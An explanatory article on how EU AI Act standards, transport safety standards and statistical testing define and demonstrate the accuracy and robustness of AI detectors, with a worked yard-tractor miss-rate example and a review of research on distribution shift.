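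A finished standard also has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. EN 18286, on quality management, passed its vote in June 2026, but CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), marked it "Not Harmonized". Outsiders have trouble following these steps. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access even to published standards, and in November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how standards are developed. If the standards determine what "appropriate" means, people who might be injured have a strong interest in reading them.

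### Road vehicles and aircraft

In transport, developers rely mainly on standards from their own industries. One is ISO 21448, which covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though no part is broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue before it has enough agreement for a full standard. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision.

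The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out objectives for machine learning in a 2024 concept paper and proposed its first detailed AI specifications in November 2025. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been drafting a joint process standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

| | Who limits the errors | What the developer must show about data | Inputs outside the tested range |
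|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO 21448** | The developer, with a justification | Tests of known triggering conditions and a search for unknown ones | Exploratory tests and monitoring after release |
| **ISO/PAS 8800** | The developer, working from the vehicle's safety requirements | Datasets that fit a defined range of inputs, with an analysis of their shortcomings | Run-time monitoring, fallback functions and later updates |
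| **UL 4600** | The developer, in a safety case | Evidence that training and test data suit the ODD | A safe response on leaving the ODD, and indicators that reveal surprises in use |
| **EASA's proposals and ED-324/ARP6983** | Airworthiness rules for the aircraft, the applicant for the network | Complete and representative data over stated ranges of conditions | Checks during operation that inputs stay within those ranges |

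Only aviation starts with a number set by the regulator. By convention, a failure that would prevent a large airliner from landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The applicant must still work out what miss rate this allows for a component such as a runway-detection camera. Under the three road-vehicle documents, the developer chooses the tolerable risk as well, although national rules may limit that choice.

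ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The developer has to show that the risk from hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, including the risk from those it has not yet discovered. Ways of finding these include driving long distances on public roads and varying simulated scenes at random. A scenario the developer already knows of can still be out-of-distribution. For example, engineers know that some pedestrians use wheelchairs, but the training data may contain hardly any of them. ISO 21448 would count this as a known condition, and the developer should test it directly instead of waiting to encounter a wheelchair user on a long drive.

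ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this problem more directly because it calls for separate requirements, checks and safety analysis for the dataset. If the defined inputs include people in wheelchairs at night, the developer has to account for how well the data cover them, but the document sets no minimum number of such recordings.

UL 4600 relies on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard largely lists topics that the argument must cover, and an independent assessor has to evaluate the result. After release, the developer tracks safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the argument. Suppose the safety case assumes that the vehicle detects pedestrians at least 40 metres away. If road records show that it often detects them only at shorter distances, the claim is wrong and the developer has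 to repair the design or the argument. Tracking these indicators can expose an error that every test before release missed, though possibly only after the error has endangered somebody.

EASA asks for the most explicit account of data coverage. An applicant with a runway-detection camera would list parameters such as visibility, time of day and approach angle, state the range of each, and show that the data represent the whole space defined by those ranges. (EASA uses the term ODD for these limits on the machine-learning component, whereas elsewhere the term usually refers to the limits on the whole system.) The aircraft can then check in flight whether visibility has dropped below the tested range. But the list contains only what engineers thought to measure, so a runway with unusual markings could confuse the network even when every listed parameter is well inside its range.

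Industrial machinery has long had numerical safety targets, but these are hard to apply to a neural network. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, assigns a *safety integrity level* to each protective function according to the risk it has to reduce. Each level sets a maximum failure rate for random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out relay. For software, the standard instead prescribes development methods that are more rigorous at higher levels, because a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances occur. A detector's blind spot for reflective clothing is more like a programming error than a hardware fault, but a code review would not find it because it is not in any line of code.

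ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, begins to address this by classifying AI technologies according to how far existing safety standards can cover them. It also describes how a simpler conventional function can supervise the AI or take over from it. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to turn such guidance into requirements, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

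### Four choices behind "accurate enough"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that standards bodies could not make a single number work for Article 15, because a score depends on earlier value judgements. A developer has to select metrics, decide how to balance them, choose the data for measuring them, and set the threshold. Each choice determines which errors count and who bears the risk.

The first two choices can reverse a ranking. Suppose two detectors are tested on the same 100 pedestrians. Detector A finds 90 and raises 50 false alarms, while Detector B finds 70 and raises 16 false alarms.

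| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Precision | 64% | 81% |
| Detection Accuracy | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| F2 | 83.3% | 72.0% |

*Detection Accuracy*, one of the metrics in prEN 18281, is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, misses and false alarms. prEN 18281 describes it as useful for "detecting all pedestrians in autonomous driving". But the metric gives misses and false alarms the same weight, so B scores slightly higher even though it misses three times as many people.

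The *F-score* combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number:

F = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

F1 sets β to 1 and also treats the two kinds of error equally. F2 sets β to 2, which puts A clearly ahead. The weight is β squared rather than β, so F2 counts a miss four times as much as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object to F-scores partly because an auditor would struggle to recover the original value judgement from the result. They prefer reporting the metrics separately, which for these two detectors would immediately show the buyer's trade-off.

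The developer's third choice is whom the test data should represent. A melanoma dataset can have the right proportions of women and men, and of lighter and darker skin, but still contain very few women with dark skin. The score would then be almost no evidence of how well the system works for them. The developer should also estimate how much the score would vary with a different sample of patients, and decide whether the whole range of plausible values must lie above the threshold or only the average.

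A developer might set the threshold by comparing the system with a human, but would have to choose between an average doctor and the best one. The threshold also depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while other people see a specialist only if their general practitioner notices something. An app that replaces the yearly checks would have to outperform the dermatologists. If the same app only gives the other group an extra check, a lower score might be enough.

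This is the best argument for open wording. The network and its test scores are identical in both uses, so any fixed minimum recall would be too low for one use or needlessly strict for the other. Article 15 also has to cover hiring software and border control, where a minimum recall for tumours is irrelevant. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work" under the Act and that regulators should focus on whether providers make these choices deliberately and document them.

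Their argument is convincing for a law that covers every high-risk use, but weaker for a standard about one product with one purpose. NHTSA set a pass mark for pedestrian braking that applies to small and large cars alike, although this also involved a value judgement. If the accuracy standard only sets out how providers should choose and justify a threshold, a company could carefully justify a poor one and still gain the presumption of conformity. A regulator would then have to prove that the level was inappropriate with no agreed figure for comparison. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies.

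### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues make the related argument that calling a detector robust means little until somebody specifies which aspect of its performance must remain stable (robustness *of what*) and which changes it must withstand (robustness *to what*). A pedestrian detector might keep its recall in heavy rain but raise so many false alarms that it is unusable. It might also cope with rain but fail when mud covers part of the lens.

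Two studies of networks that look for disease in medical images tested robustness in different ways. In one, the developers of a network that detected kidney cancer in tissue slides tested it against deliberate manipulation of the images. In the other, the developers trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on other images from there and on American ones. Both groups measured how far the same statistic fell, but a good result in one study would not predict a good result in the other. For either product, either test would satisfy a standard that merely required "a robustness test".

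Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers because the relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. General standards would define terms and principles. Standards for particular fields would list the relevant changes, with suitable tests, and link them to a repository of recommended methods that the standards organisations would keep up to date. Developers could propose additions, which would have no official force until the next revision. For port vehicles, the standard for their field could supply the list of test conditions that the operator would otherwise have to draw up alone.

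The Commission's 2023 request supports Tamponi and colleagues. It allowed general standards but called for specifications for particular uses where relevant, with verifiable requirements and at least a range of technical options. A report by the Commission's own research centre, which they also cite, instead recommended a small number of general standards clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. Plans published since then still favour the general approach. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the new accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". Internationally, the next part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks reached the draft stage in February 2026. According to BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), it covers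 statistical methods, which suggests another general document.

Layered standards would cost a lot to maintain, and the organisations responsible are already late with the general layer. Companies that propose tests for the repository may also favour those that their own products pass. A public list of conditions would encourage developers to prepare for exactly those conditions, as carmakers do for track tests. Even so, a list for each field would be better than the current system, where a supplier can choose both the conditions and the pass mark, and a small buyer has no reference for questioning either.

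## Deriving an accuracy threshold and showing that it is met

The port operator can derive its own accuracy threshold from the harm it is prepared to tolerate. In this example, a driverless tractor pulls trailers around a yard where people also walk. It has a camera with a pedestrian detector, and a laser scanner as a second sensor. The numbers are invented.

### From injuries to the camera's miss rate

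Suppose the operator will accept at most one injury per million operating hours. People usually step aside when a slow tractor keeps coming, so the operator estimates that one in ten failures to react to a person ends in an injury. The tractor must therefore fail to react at most 0.00001 times per operating hour. At that rate, a fleet of 20 tractors, each working 5,000 hours a year, would have about one such failure a year and one injury every ten years.

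A tractor meets a person every 10 hours, or 0.1 times per hour. Dividing the tolerable failures per hour by the encounters per hour gives the share of encounters that may go wrong:

0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 encounter in 10,000

The tractor stops if either sensor reports a person, so an encounter goes wrong only if both sensors miss. If the scanner misses 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses, the camera's limit is

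0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01, or 1% of the people it should detect

That 1% is the camera's performance target, and it depends on the yard as well as the camera. In a busier yard, where the tractor meets someone every hour, the same steps give a limit of 0.1%, so a camera that is good enough for the first yard could exceed the second yard's limit by a factor of ten.

The first number, the tolerable rate of injuries, has to come from outside the arithmetic. For road vehicles, the usual starting point is positive risk balance, the principle that the machine should cause no more harm on average than human drivers do. The operator could take a rate from the accident record of its manned tractors, though one port may have had too few injuries for that rate to be reliable.

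In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts positive risk balance as a minimum but argues that an average is not enough. He imagines that automation cuts US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Hardly anybody would accept that outcome. In the yard, the equivalent would be a tractor whose rare failures all involved staff in reflective jackets. The operator therefore needs limits for particular groups and conditions as well as for the average.

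### When both sensors miss the same person

The scanner's miss rate of 1 in 100 has to hold for the people the camera misses. A supplier is more likely to quote the scanner's miss rate for everybody, and the two rates are equal only if the sensors fail independently. They may not, because dense fog can block a camera's view and scatter a laser beam, and a pallet can hide a crouching person from both sensors.

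| Of the people the camera misses, the scanner also misses | Highest tolerable miss rate for the camera |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 0.01% |

In the last row the scanner adds nothing, and the camera has to meet the limit for the whole tractor alone.

Engineers have long had the same problem with redundant hardware. In the functional-safety standard IEC 61508, a factor β stands for the share of failures that hit both channels at once. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) sets out the formula for two redundant channels, which has a squared term for separate failures and a further term, proportional to β, for common ones. A simplified version for encounters, in which each sensor misses a share *p* of people, is

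share missed by both = ((1 − β) × *p*)² + β × *p*

If *p* is 1% and β is zero, both sensors miss 1 person in 10,000. A β of 1% roughly doubles that share, and a β of 10% raises it to about 1 in 900. The squared term is so small that a few failures common to both sensors outweigh it.

Adding networks instead of sensors raises the same question. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) analyses committees of *n* networks that work as long as at least *k* members do. The binomial formula for such a committee applies only if the members fail independently and equally often. Networks trained on the same recordings probably share some blind spots, so a committee of them may be little more reliable than a single network.

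In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) review ways to reduce the test driving that a safety argument needs, including redundancy. In their view, a developer can count on redundancy only after analysing whether the channels are independent, which requires full knowledge of the system's internals. A port operator rarely has that knowledge, but it can ask the supplier for a list of the people the camera missed in testing and how many of them the scanner found.

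### From encounters to frames

The 1% limit applies to encounters, but suppliers usually report recall per frame. Suppose the camera records ten frames between the moment a person comes into range and the last moment at which the tractor can stop, and that the software raises an alarm after three hits. The encounter then fails if the detector finds the person in two frames or fewer. If the frames are independent and the recall per frame is *r*, the binomial formula gives the chance of this:

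(1 − *r*)¹⁰ + 10 × *r* × (1 − *r*)⁹ + 45 × *r*² × (1 − *r*)⁸

The three terms are the chances of no hit, one hit and two hits. At a recall of 60% per frame, the camera misses about 1.2% of encounters, just over the limit. At 70%, it misses about 0.16%. A detector that misses the person in 30% of frames could therefore meet the target comfortably.

Requiring three hits instead of one makes misses more likely but reduces false alarms. A detector that reports a non-existent person in 5% of frames would raise an alarm in 40% of all ten-frame stretches if one hit were enough, but in only 1.2% if three were required. Both figures again assume that the frames are independent.

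Misses in successive frames are seldom independent. If the detector misses a worker because of their jacket, the jacket is still there in the next frame. In the extreme case, the detector sees a person in all ten frames or in none. The share of missed encounters then equals the share of missed frames, so the recall per frame has to be 99%.

Real detectors probably lie between these extremes. Suppose a detector never recognises 2% of the people in the yard and finds everybody else in 70% of frames. Its average recall per frame is 68.6%, for which the binomial formula gives a missed-encounter rate of 0.22%. The detector would actually miss about 2.2% of encounters, ten times the predicted rate and more than double the limit. The operator can't detect this from recall per frame, so the contract should set the limit per encounter and the operator should count encounters in the test.

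### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives an accuracy threshold for a network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The network is part of an emergency braking system that can warn the crew or apply the brakes, but the derivation covers only the warning. The pilots are still expected to spot the signs themselves, so a faulty warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of one in a thousand per flight hour.

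An earlier safety assessment of the same system had divided that allowance among its parts and given missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 flights. It then halved the budget, assuming that an aircraft encounters two signs on an average four-hour flight. The probability that the detector misses a sign must therefore be at most 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

The network has twelve images in which to find each sign, a number that follows from the aircraft's speed and stopping distance. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and it needs another 20 metres to brake. The camera has to pick up the sign within 85 metres, which leaves about 19 metres, and the aircraft covers that in a little over a second.

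Pai then applied the binomial formula. If the software confirms a sign after six hits in twelve images, the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images. He set the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. Requiring seven hits would lower the 12.4% limit to roughly 9%, and requiring five would raise it to nearly 18%. According to the formula, a network with 90% recall per image would miss only about one sign in 20,000.

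That result assumes that the images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that successive images from one camera are not. He answers that a developer may assume independence to set the requirements, but not to show that a finished system meets them. He also argues that a network that meets all the requirements will meet the safety objective whether or not its errors are random.

The second argument works only if the developer tests the per-sign requirement as well as the per-image one. A network that misses 10% of images because it never recognises one sign in ten would just meet the per-image requirement, but it would miss signs 500 times as often as the safety objective allows. Pai lists a separate limit on missed signs, and that limit is the one that protects the aircraft. The per-image limit is mainly useful for guiding development.

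Pai also calculates how much test data is needed to check the image requirement. To estimate the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance that the estimate is further off, the developer needs 26,393 independent images. He describes this figure as pessimistic because the inequality behind it holds for any distribution of errors. The usual normal approximation would reduce it to below 7,000. His derivation leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic.

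### Why a safety integrity level is not a miss rate

A supplier might offer the port operator a safety integrity level (SIL) from IEC 61508 instead of a miss rate. The standard defines these levels on two scales. For protective functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, it limits the share of demands on which the function fails. According to the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, this share is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for SIL 1, the weakest level, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 covers rates from 0.000001 up to 0.00001.

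Each yard tractor meets a person about 500 times a year, so the hourly scale applies. On that scale, the tolerable rate of 0.00001 per hour is at the least strict edge of SIL 1. If the per-encounter scale were used by mistake, the tractor's limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters would look like SIL 3, so a buyer who compares levels without checking the scale could be badly misled.

The hourly limit also covers the whole chain from sensor to brake. Schneider Electric explains that the designer adds up the failure rates of all the parts, and the total has to stay below the limit. The yard calculation allocated the entire hourly limit to the two sensors. If the brakes and their controller take up a fifth of it, the camera's limit falls from 1% to 0.8%.

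Even on the right scale, a SIL is not evidence of how often a detector misses people, because those misses resemble programming errors more than hardware faults. *Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), points out that engineers cannot always include such systematic faults in a reliability calculation. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so Pai can assign it a failure probability only because the images vary. His formula adds up the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong. A detector's failure rate can therefore change as soon as different people appear in its images, whereas a relay's stays much the same in any yard with a similar climate and workload.

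The next edition of IEC 61508 seems unlikely to change this. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The summary of changes mentions a clarification about artificial intelligence (AI) in the scope, but no numerical limits for AI.

### How many encounters without a miss

Once the operator has its 1% limit, it needs enough test encounters to show that the camera meets it. Suppose the true miss rate is exactly α. The chance that the camera detects one person is 1 − α, and the chance that it detects *n* independent people in a row is (1 − α)ⁿ. The operator wants a camera this bad to pass with a probability of at most δ, so it needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives the *zero-failure bound*:

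*n* = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α), rounded up

With α = 1% and δ = 5%, *n* is 299. If the camera detects people in 299 independent encounters without a miss, the operator has shown at 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. For small limits at this confidence, *n* is about 3/α, so a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 encounters. Patel and Jung explain that a test that is valid for any distribution of errors requires at least *n* encounters.

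The 95% means that a camera with a miss rate above 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the camera is good enough. If a supplier submits twenty bad cameras, one of them may well pass.

Even a camera that misses only 0.5% of people, half the limit, would fail this test more often than not. The operator can make it easier for good cameras to pass by allowing one miss, but then needs 473 encounters for the same confidence.

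| True miss rate | Passes with no miss in 299 | Passes with at most one miss in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

Both tests protect the operator equally well against a camera at the limit, but the longer one is fairer to the supplier. To pass either test reliably, a supplier has to build a camera several times better than the contract requires.

The operator must choose between the tests in advance. Suppose it plans for 299 encounters, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 473, passing the camera if there is no second miss. A camera with a miss rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues warn against this practice, known as optional stopping. Sequential tests can allow it because their stopping rules are designed for repeated looks at the data,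 but the operator must fix those rules before the test begins.

The bound also shows that the second sensor reduces the testing needed. To demonstrate the limit of 1 in 10,000 directly for the whole tractor, the operator would need 29,956 encounters without a failure, which would take about 300,000 operating hours at one encounter every 10 hours. The camera's 299 encounters take about 3,000 hours.

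However, this saving relies on the claim that the scanner misses only 1 in 100 of the people the camera misses. To show that in the same way, the operator needs 299 people whom the camera missed and the scanner found. A camera with a miss rate of 1% produces that many misses after about 30,000 encounters, so a direct demonstration removes the saving. The operator could collect camera misses faster by testing in glare or darkness, where cameras miss more people. Those tests would not show how well the scanner detects people in fog, and the case for independence would still depend partly on an engineer's judgement about how the two sensors work.

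### Kilometres without false braking

ISO 21448 includes a worked example for the opposite error, false braking by an emergency braking system. The result is a driving distance instead of a number of encounters. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the derivation.

The example starts from traffic statistics. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions with human drivers. The developer requires false brakings to be at least as rare as that, and can add a safety factor. If *A* is the tolerable number of events per kilometre, the test vehicles have to drive

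distance = −ln(δ) / *A*

without a single false braking. This is the zero-failure bound again, for events that can happen at any point on the road. At 95% confidence the distance is about three times the average interval between tolerable events. If the statistics give one collision per million kilometres (another invented figure), the vehicles must cover three million. If the system brakes falsely along the way, it fails, and the developer may have to modify it and start again from zero.

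The comparison is strict because it treats every false braking as a collision. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to correct for this by estimating three probabilities: that the false braking happens when it could do harm, that nobody can then control the situation, and that the result is serious enough to count. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in 20% of false brakings, its driver cannot avoid a collision in 10% of those cases, and half of the collisions are serious enough to count. One false braking in 100 then causes such a collision, and the required distance falls from three million kilometres to 30,000.

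Such corrections are legitimate, but each needs evidence. If drivers fail to avoid the collision in 20% of cases rather than the assumed 10%, the developer has driven only half the necessary distance. One of the probabilities may also depend on the system, for example if it tends to brake falsely in dense traffic, where another car is usually close behind.

The yard calculation contains a similar step, because it divides the tolerable failures by the rate of encounters. ISO 21448 allows a developer to estimate the two quantities separately, as long as their error probabilities add up to no more than the total allowed. For 95% confidence overall, the operator could estimate the encounter rate at 97.5% confidence and test the camera at 97.5%, which raises the number of encounters required without a miss from 299 to 368. The operator would need this stricter test if it had only a few weeks of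 records on how often people cross the tractor's path.

Lowering the confidence level is the easiest way to shorten a test. A test distance equal to the average interval between tolerable events gives only 63% confidence, while 99% confidence requires 4.6 times that distance. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level, so a developer could claim to have followed the example with a test that an unacceptable system would pass more than a third of the time. A buyer should therefore ask for both the confidence level and the test distance.

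Developers would also like to count experience with earlier versions of a system. With Bayesian statistics, they can use that experience to set a prior estimate of the failure rate, then update the estimate with new data. Betschinske and colleagues find no agreed method for turning experience with an older system into such an estimate, and warn that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably. After comparing ten ways to reduce test driving, they conclude that none can replace it completely.

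### Frames from one recording

These numbers all refer to independent units. A camera that records ten frames per encounter collects 300 frames in 30 encounters, but these do not meet the bound's requirement of 299 independent units. The ten frames from each encounter show the same person in the same clothes and the same light. If the detector detects the person in the first frame, it will probably do so in the other nine, so they add little evidence. Thirty encounters without a miss show at 95% confidence only that the miss rate is at most 9.5%.

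Patel and Jung tested whether lidar-based car detectors kept their share of wrong detections below various limits when conditions changed. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they treated each frame as independent, but only 5 did when they treated each recording as one unit. The data came from two public driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI. In nuScenes, labelled frames are half a second apart and a recording lasts about 20 seconds, so each recording contains dozens of views of much the same scene. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, about half the number the bound requires for a 1% limit.

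Recordings may not be fully independent either. Patel and Jung note that some nuScenes recordings are pieces of one longer drive and so share the same vehicle, day and weather. Likewise, 299 encounters recorded with the same six workers during one dry week cover only six people and one kind of weather. No simple formula gives the number of independent units in such a sample. The operator can reduce the problem by spreading the encounters over many days, people and parts of the yard, which is why 299 encounters recorded on purpose cost more than 299 taken from one busy afternoon.

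### What the sample covers

The zero-failure bound holds only for the mix of conditions the encounters came from. If the operator tests only during the day shift, a camera that fails only at night will pass no matter how many encounters the test includes.

Sampling day and night in their true proportions corrects the average, but the test could still miss a weakness at night. Suppose a tenth of the encounters happen after dark. A camera that misses 5% of people at night and nobody by day has an average miss rate of 0.5%. It meets the overall limit but exposes the night shift to five times the risk that the limit was meant to allow. This is a milder form of Koopman's objection to averages. The remedy is to test the limit separately in each condition that matters.

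Suppose the operator chooses daylight, darkness and rain after dark. With 299 encounters in each condition, each test has a 5% chance of passing a camera that misses 1% of people. If the camera is that bad in all three conditions, the chance that it passes at least one test is about 14%. Patel and Jung therefore divide the error probability by the number of results a safety argument relies on. With three results, each test may have at most a 1.67% chance of passing such a camera, which raises the requirement to 408 encounters without a miss in each condition, or 1,224 in total.

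The operator needs this correction if it plans to approve the tractor for each condition the tractor passes. If it will buy the tractor only after a pass in all three, 299 encounters per condition keep the risk of a wrong purchase at 5%, because a camera that is too weak in one condition must still pass that condition's test. Neither number supports a claim about snow, which the operator did not sample.

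## How far in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

The operator of a port where it rarely snows has few chances to test cameras in snow, and would like to assume that the camera that scores best in dry weather will also do best in snow. Research on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, supports this assumption better than one might expect.

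Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train many models on the same data and test each on two sets, one from the training distribution and one from a shifted distribution with the same classes. They plot each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical. If the points form a rising line, in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy. R² measures how well the line fits. At 1, every point lies on the line, and at 0, the line explains none of the variation between models.

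### Rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues ran this experiment with two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Developers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, so the high scores might have applied only to those images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and following the original selection and labelling instructions.

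Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than chance could explain with 10,000 images. But the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the new score was roughly

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

with both accuracies in per cent. For a model that had scored 93.5%, the formula gives 85.3%, and the model actually scored 85.2%. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11. Because both slopes are above 1, each point gained on the old test was worth more than a point on the new one. If developers had merely fitted their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, and they lost less than older ones.

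Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the originals, even though they had tried to copy the original process. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet.

### Lines, clouds and the probit scale

Rebuilding a test set shifts the distribution only slightly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. They tested more than 3,000 models on tasks that included satellite images and animal photos taken by automatic cameras.

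| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Later images, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, with earlier training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs only | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random (Gaussian) noise | 0.44 |

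Miller and colleagues list the animal photographs among the shifts with a linear trend, but the trend leaves almost half of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.536).

They fitted these lines on a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On an ordinary scale, the steps from 50% to 51% and from 98% to 99% are the same length, although the second halves the number of errors. On the probit scale, the second step is about eleven times as long as the first. A straight line on this scale also never predicts an accuracy above 100%.

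Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved models along the same line. A supplier who only adds more recordings from the same sunny yards can therefore expect better scores in both conditions, with the gap between them still predicted by that line.

The linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy did not hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test breast cancer recognition. The out-of-distribution images came from a hospital whose slides were not in the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (random guessing) to 95% on the new one. The scatter remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

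The broadest of these studies, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), found that such failures are common. Wenzel and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on new tasks, more than 31,000 times. They saw four patterns across 172 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets.

| Pattern in the plot | What a better familiar score tells a buyer |
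|---|---|
| Rising line | The model will probably do better under the shift |
| Vertical line: similar familiar scores, mostly near 100%, but very different shifted ones | Almost nothing |
| Flat line near zero: every model fails under the shift | Nothing, because no candidate is usable |
| Cloud with no trend | Almost nothing |

Wenzel and colleagues never found higher in-distribution accuracy systematically going with lower out-of-distribution accuracy, so they still recommend maximising in-distribution accuracy. They accept that such trade-offs may exist, but suspect they are uncommon unless someone chose the test images to defeat the models. Later studies have found some, including *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which traces them to noisy data and irrelevant features.

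Their recommendation is sensible for a developer who has no out-of-distribution data. Averaged over all tasks, in-distribution accuracy predicted out-of-distribution accuracy better than any other measure taken on in-distribution data. Adding scores on artificially corrupted images improved the prediction little. Test results on other real out-of-distribution data predicted it better than in-distribution accuracy did.

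The vertical line is the most worrying pattern for acceptance. Detectors that are serious candidates for a safety function will usually all have in-distribution accuracy close to 100%, and in this pattern the small differences between them don't predict which will perform well under the shift.

### Why accurate models fail on the same images

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, attribute the linear trend to models making similar mistakes. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and each model gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The images then fall into four groups: 60% that all three get right, 10% that only the better two get right, 10% that only the best gets right, and 20% that all three get wrong. If a distribution shift reduces the first group to 50% and the next two to 8% each, the scores become 50%,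 58% and 66%, which lie on a straight line when plotted against the original scores.

Real models come close to this ideal. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images. For about three quarters of the pairs, the figure was below 5%. When networks make the same errors, combining them helps less, but their ranking is more stable. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports a medical example, in which networks that classify brain tumours made largely the same errors and combining them brought little benefit.

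Mania and Sra also show two ways the linear trend can fail. A large shift might change the blocks to 50%, 40% and 0%, which gives scores of 50%, 90% and 90%. If the models instead make their mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one between the old and new ImageNet tests can turn scores of 60%, 70% and 80% into 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model last.

The operator can therefore trust a dry-weather ranking more when the cameras fail on the same people. If one camera misses people wearing reflective strips and another misses people who crouch, the ranking depends on how often each case occurs in the yard. Mania and Sra's condition is hard to use in advance, however. They measure a shift by how much it changes the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers, which requires labelled data from the shifted distribution.

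### Effective robustness

A model that is more accurate on familiar data is usually also more accurate under a shift, so a high score on shifted data doesn't show that its developers did anything specific to make it robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates the effect of robustness from that of accuracy on familiar data. In its example, model A scores 80% on the familiar test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better under the shift, but it loses 14 points while A loses only 5.

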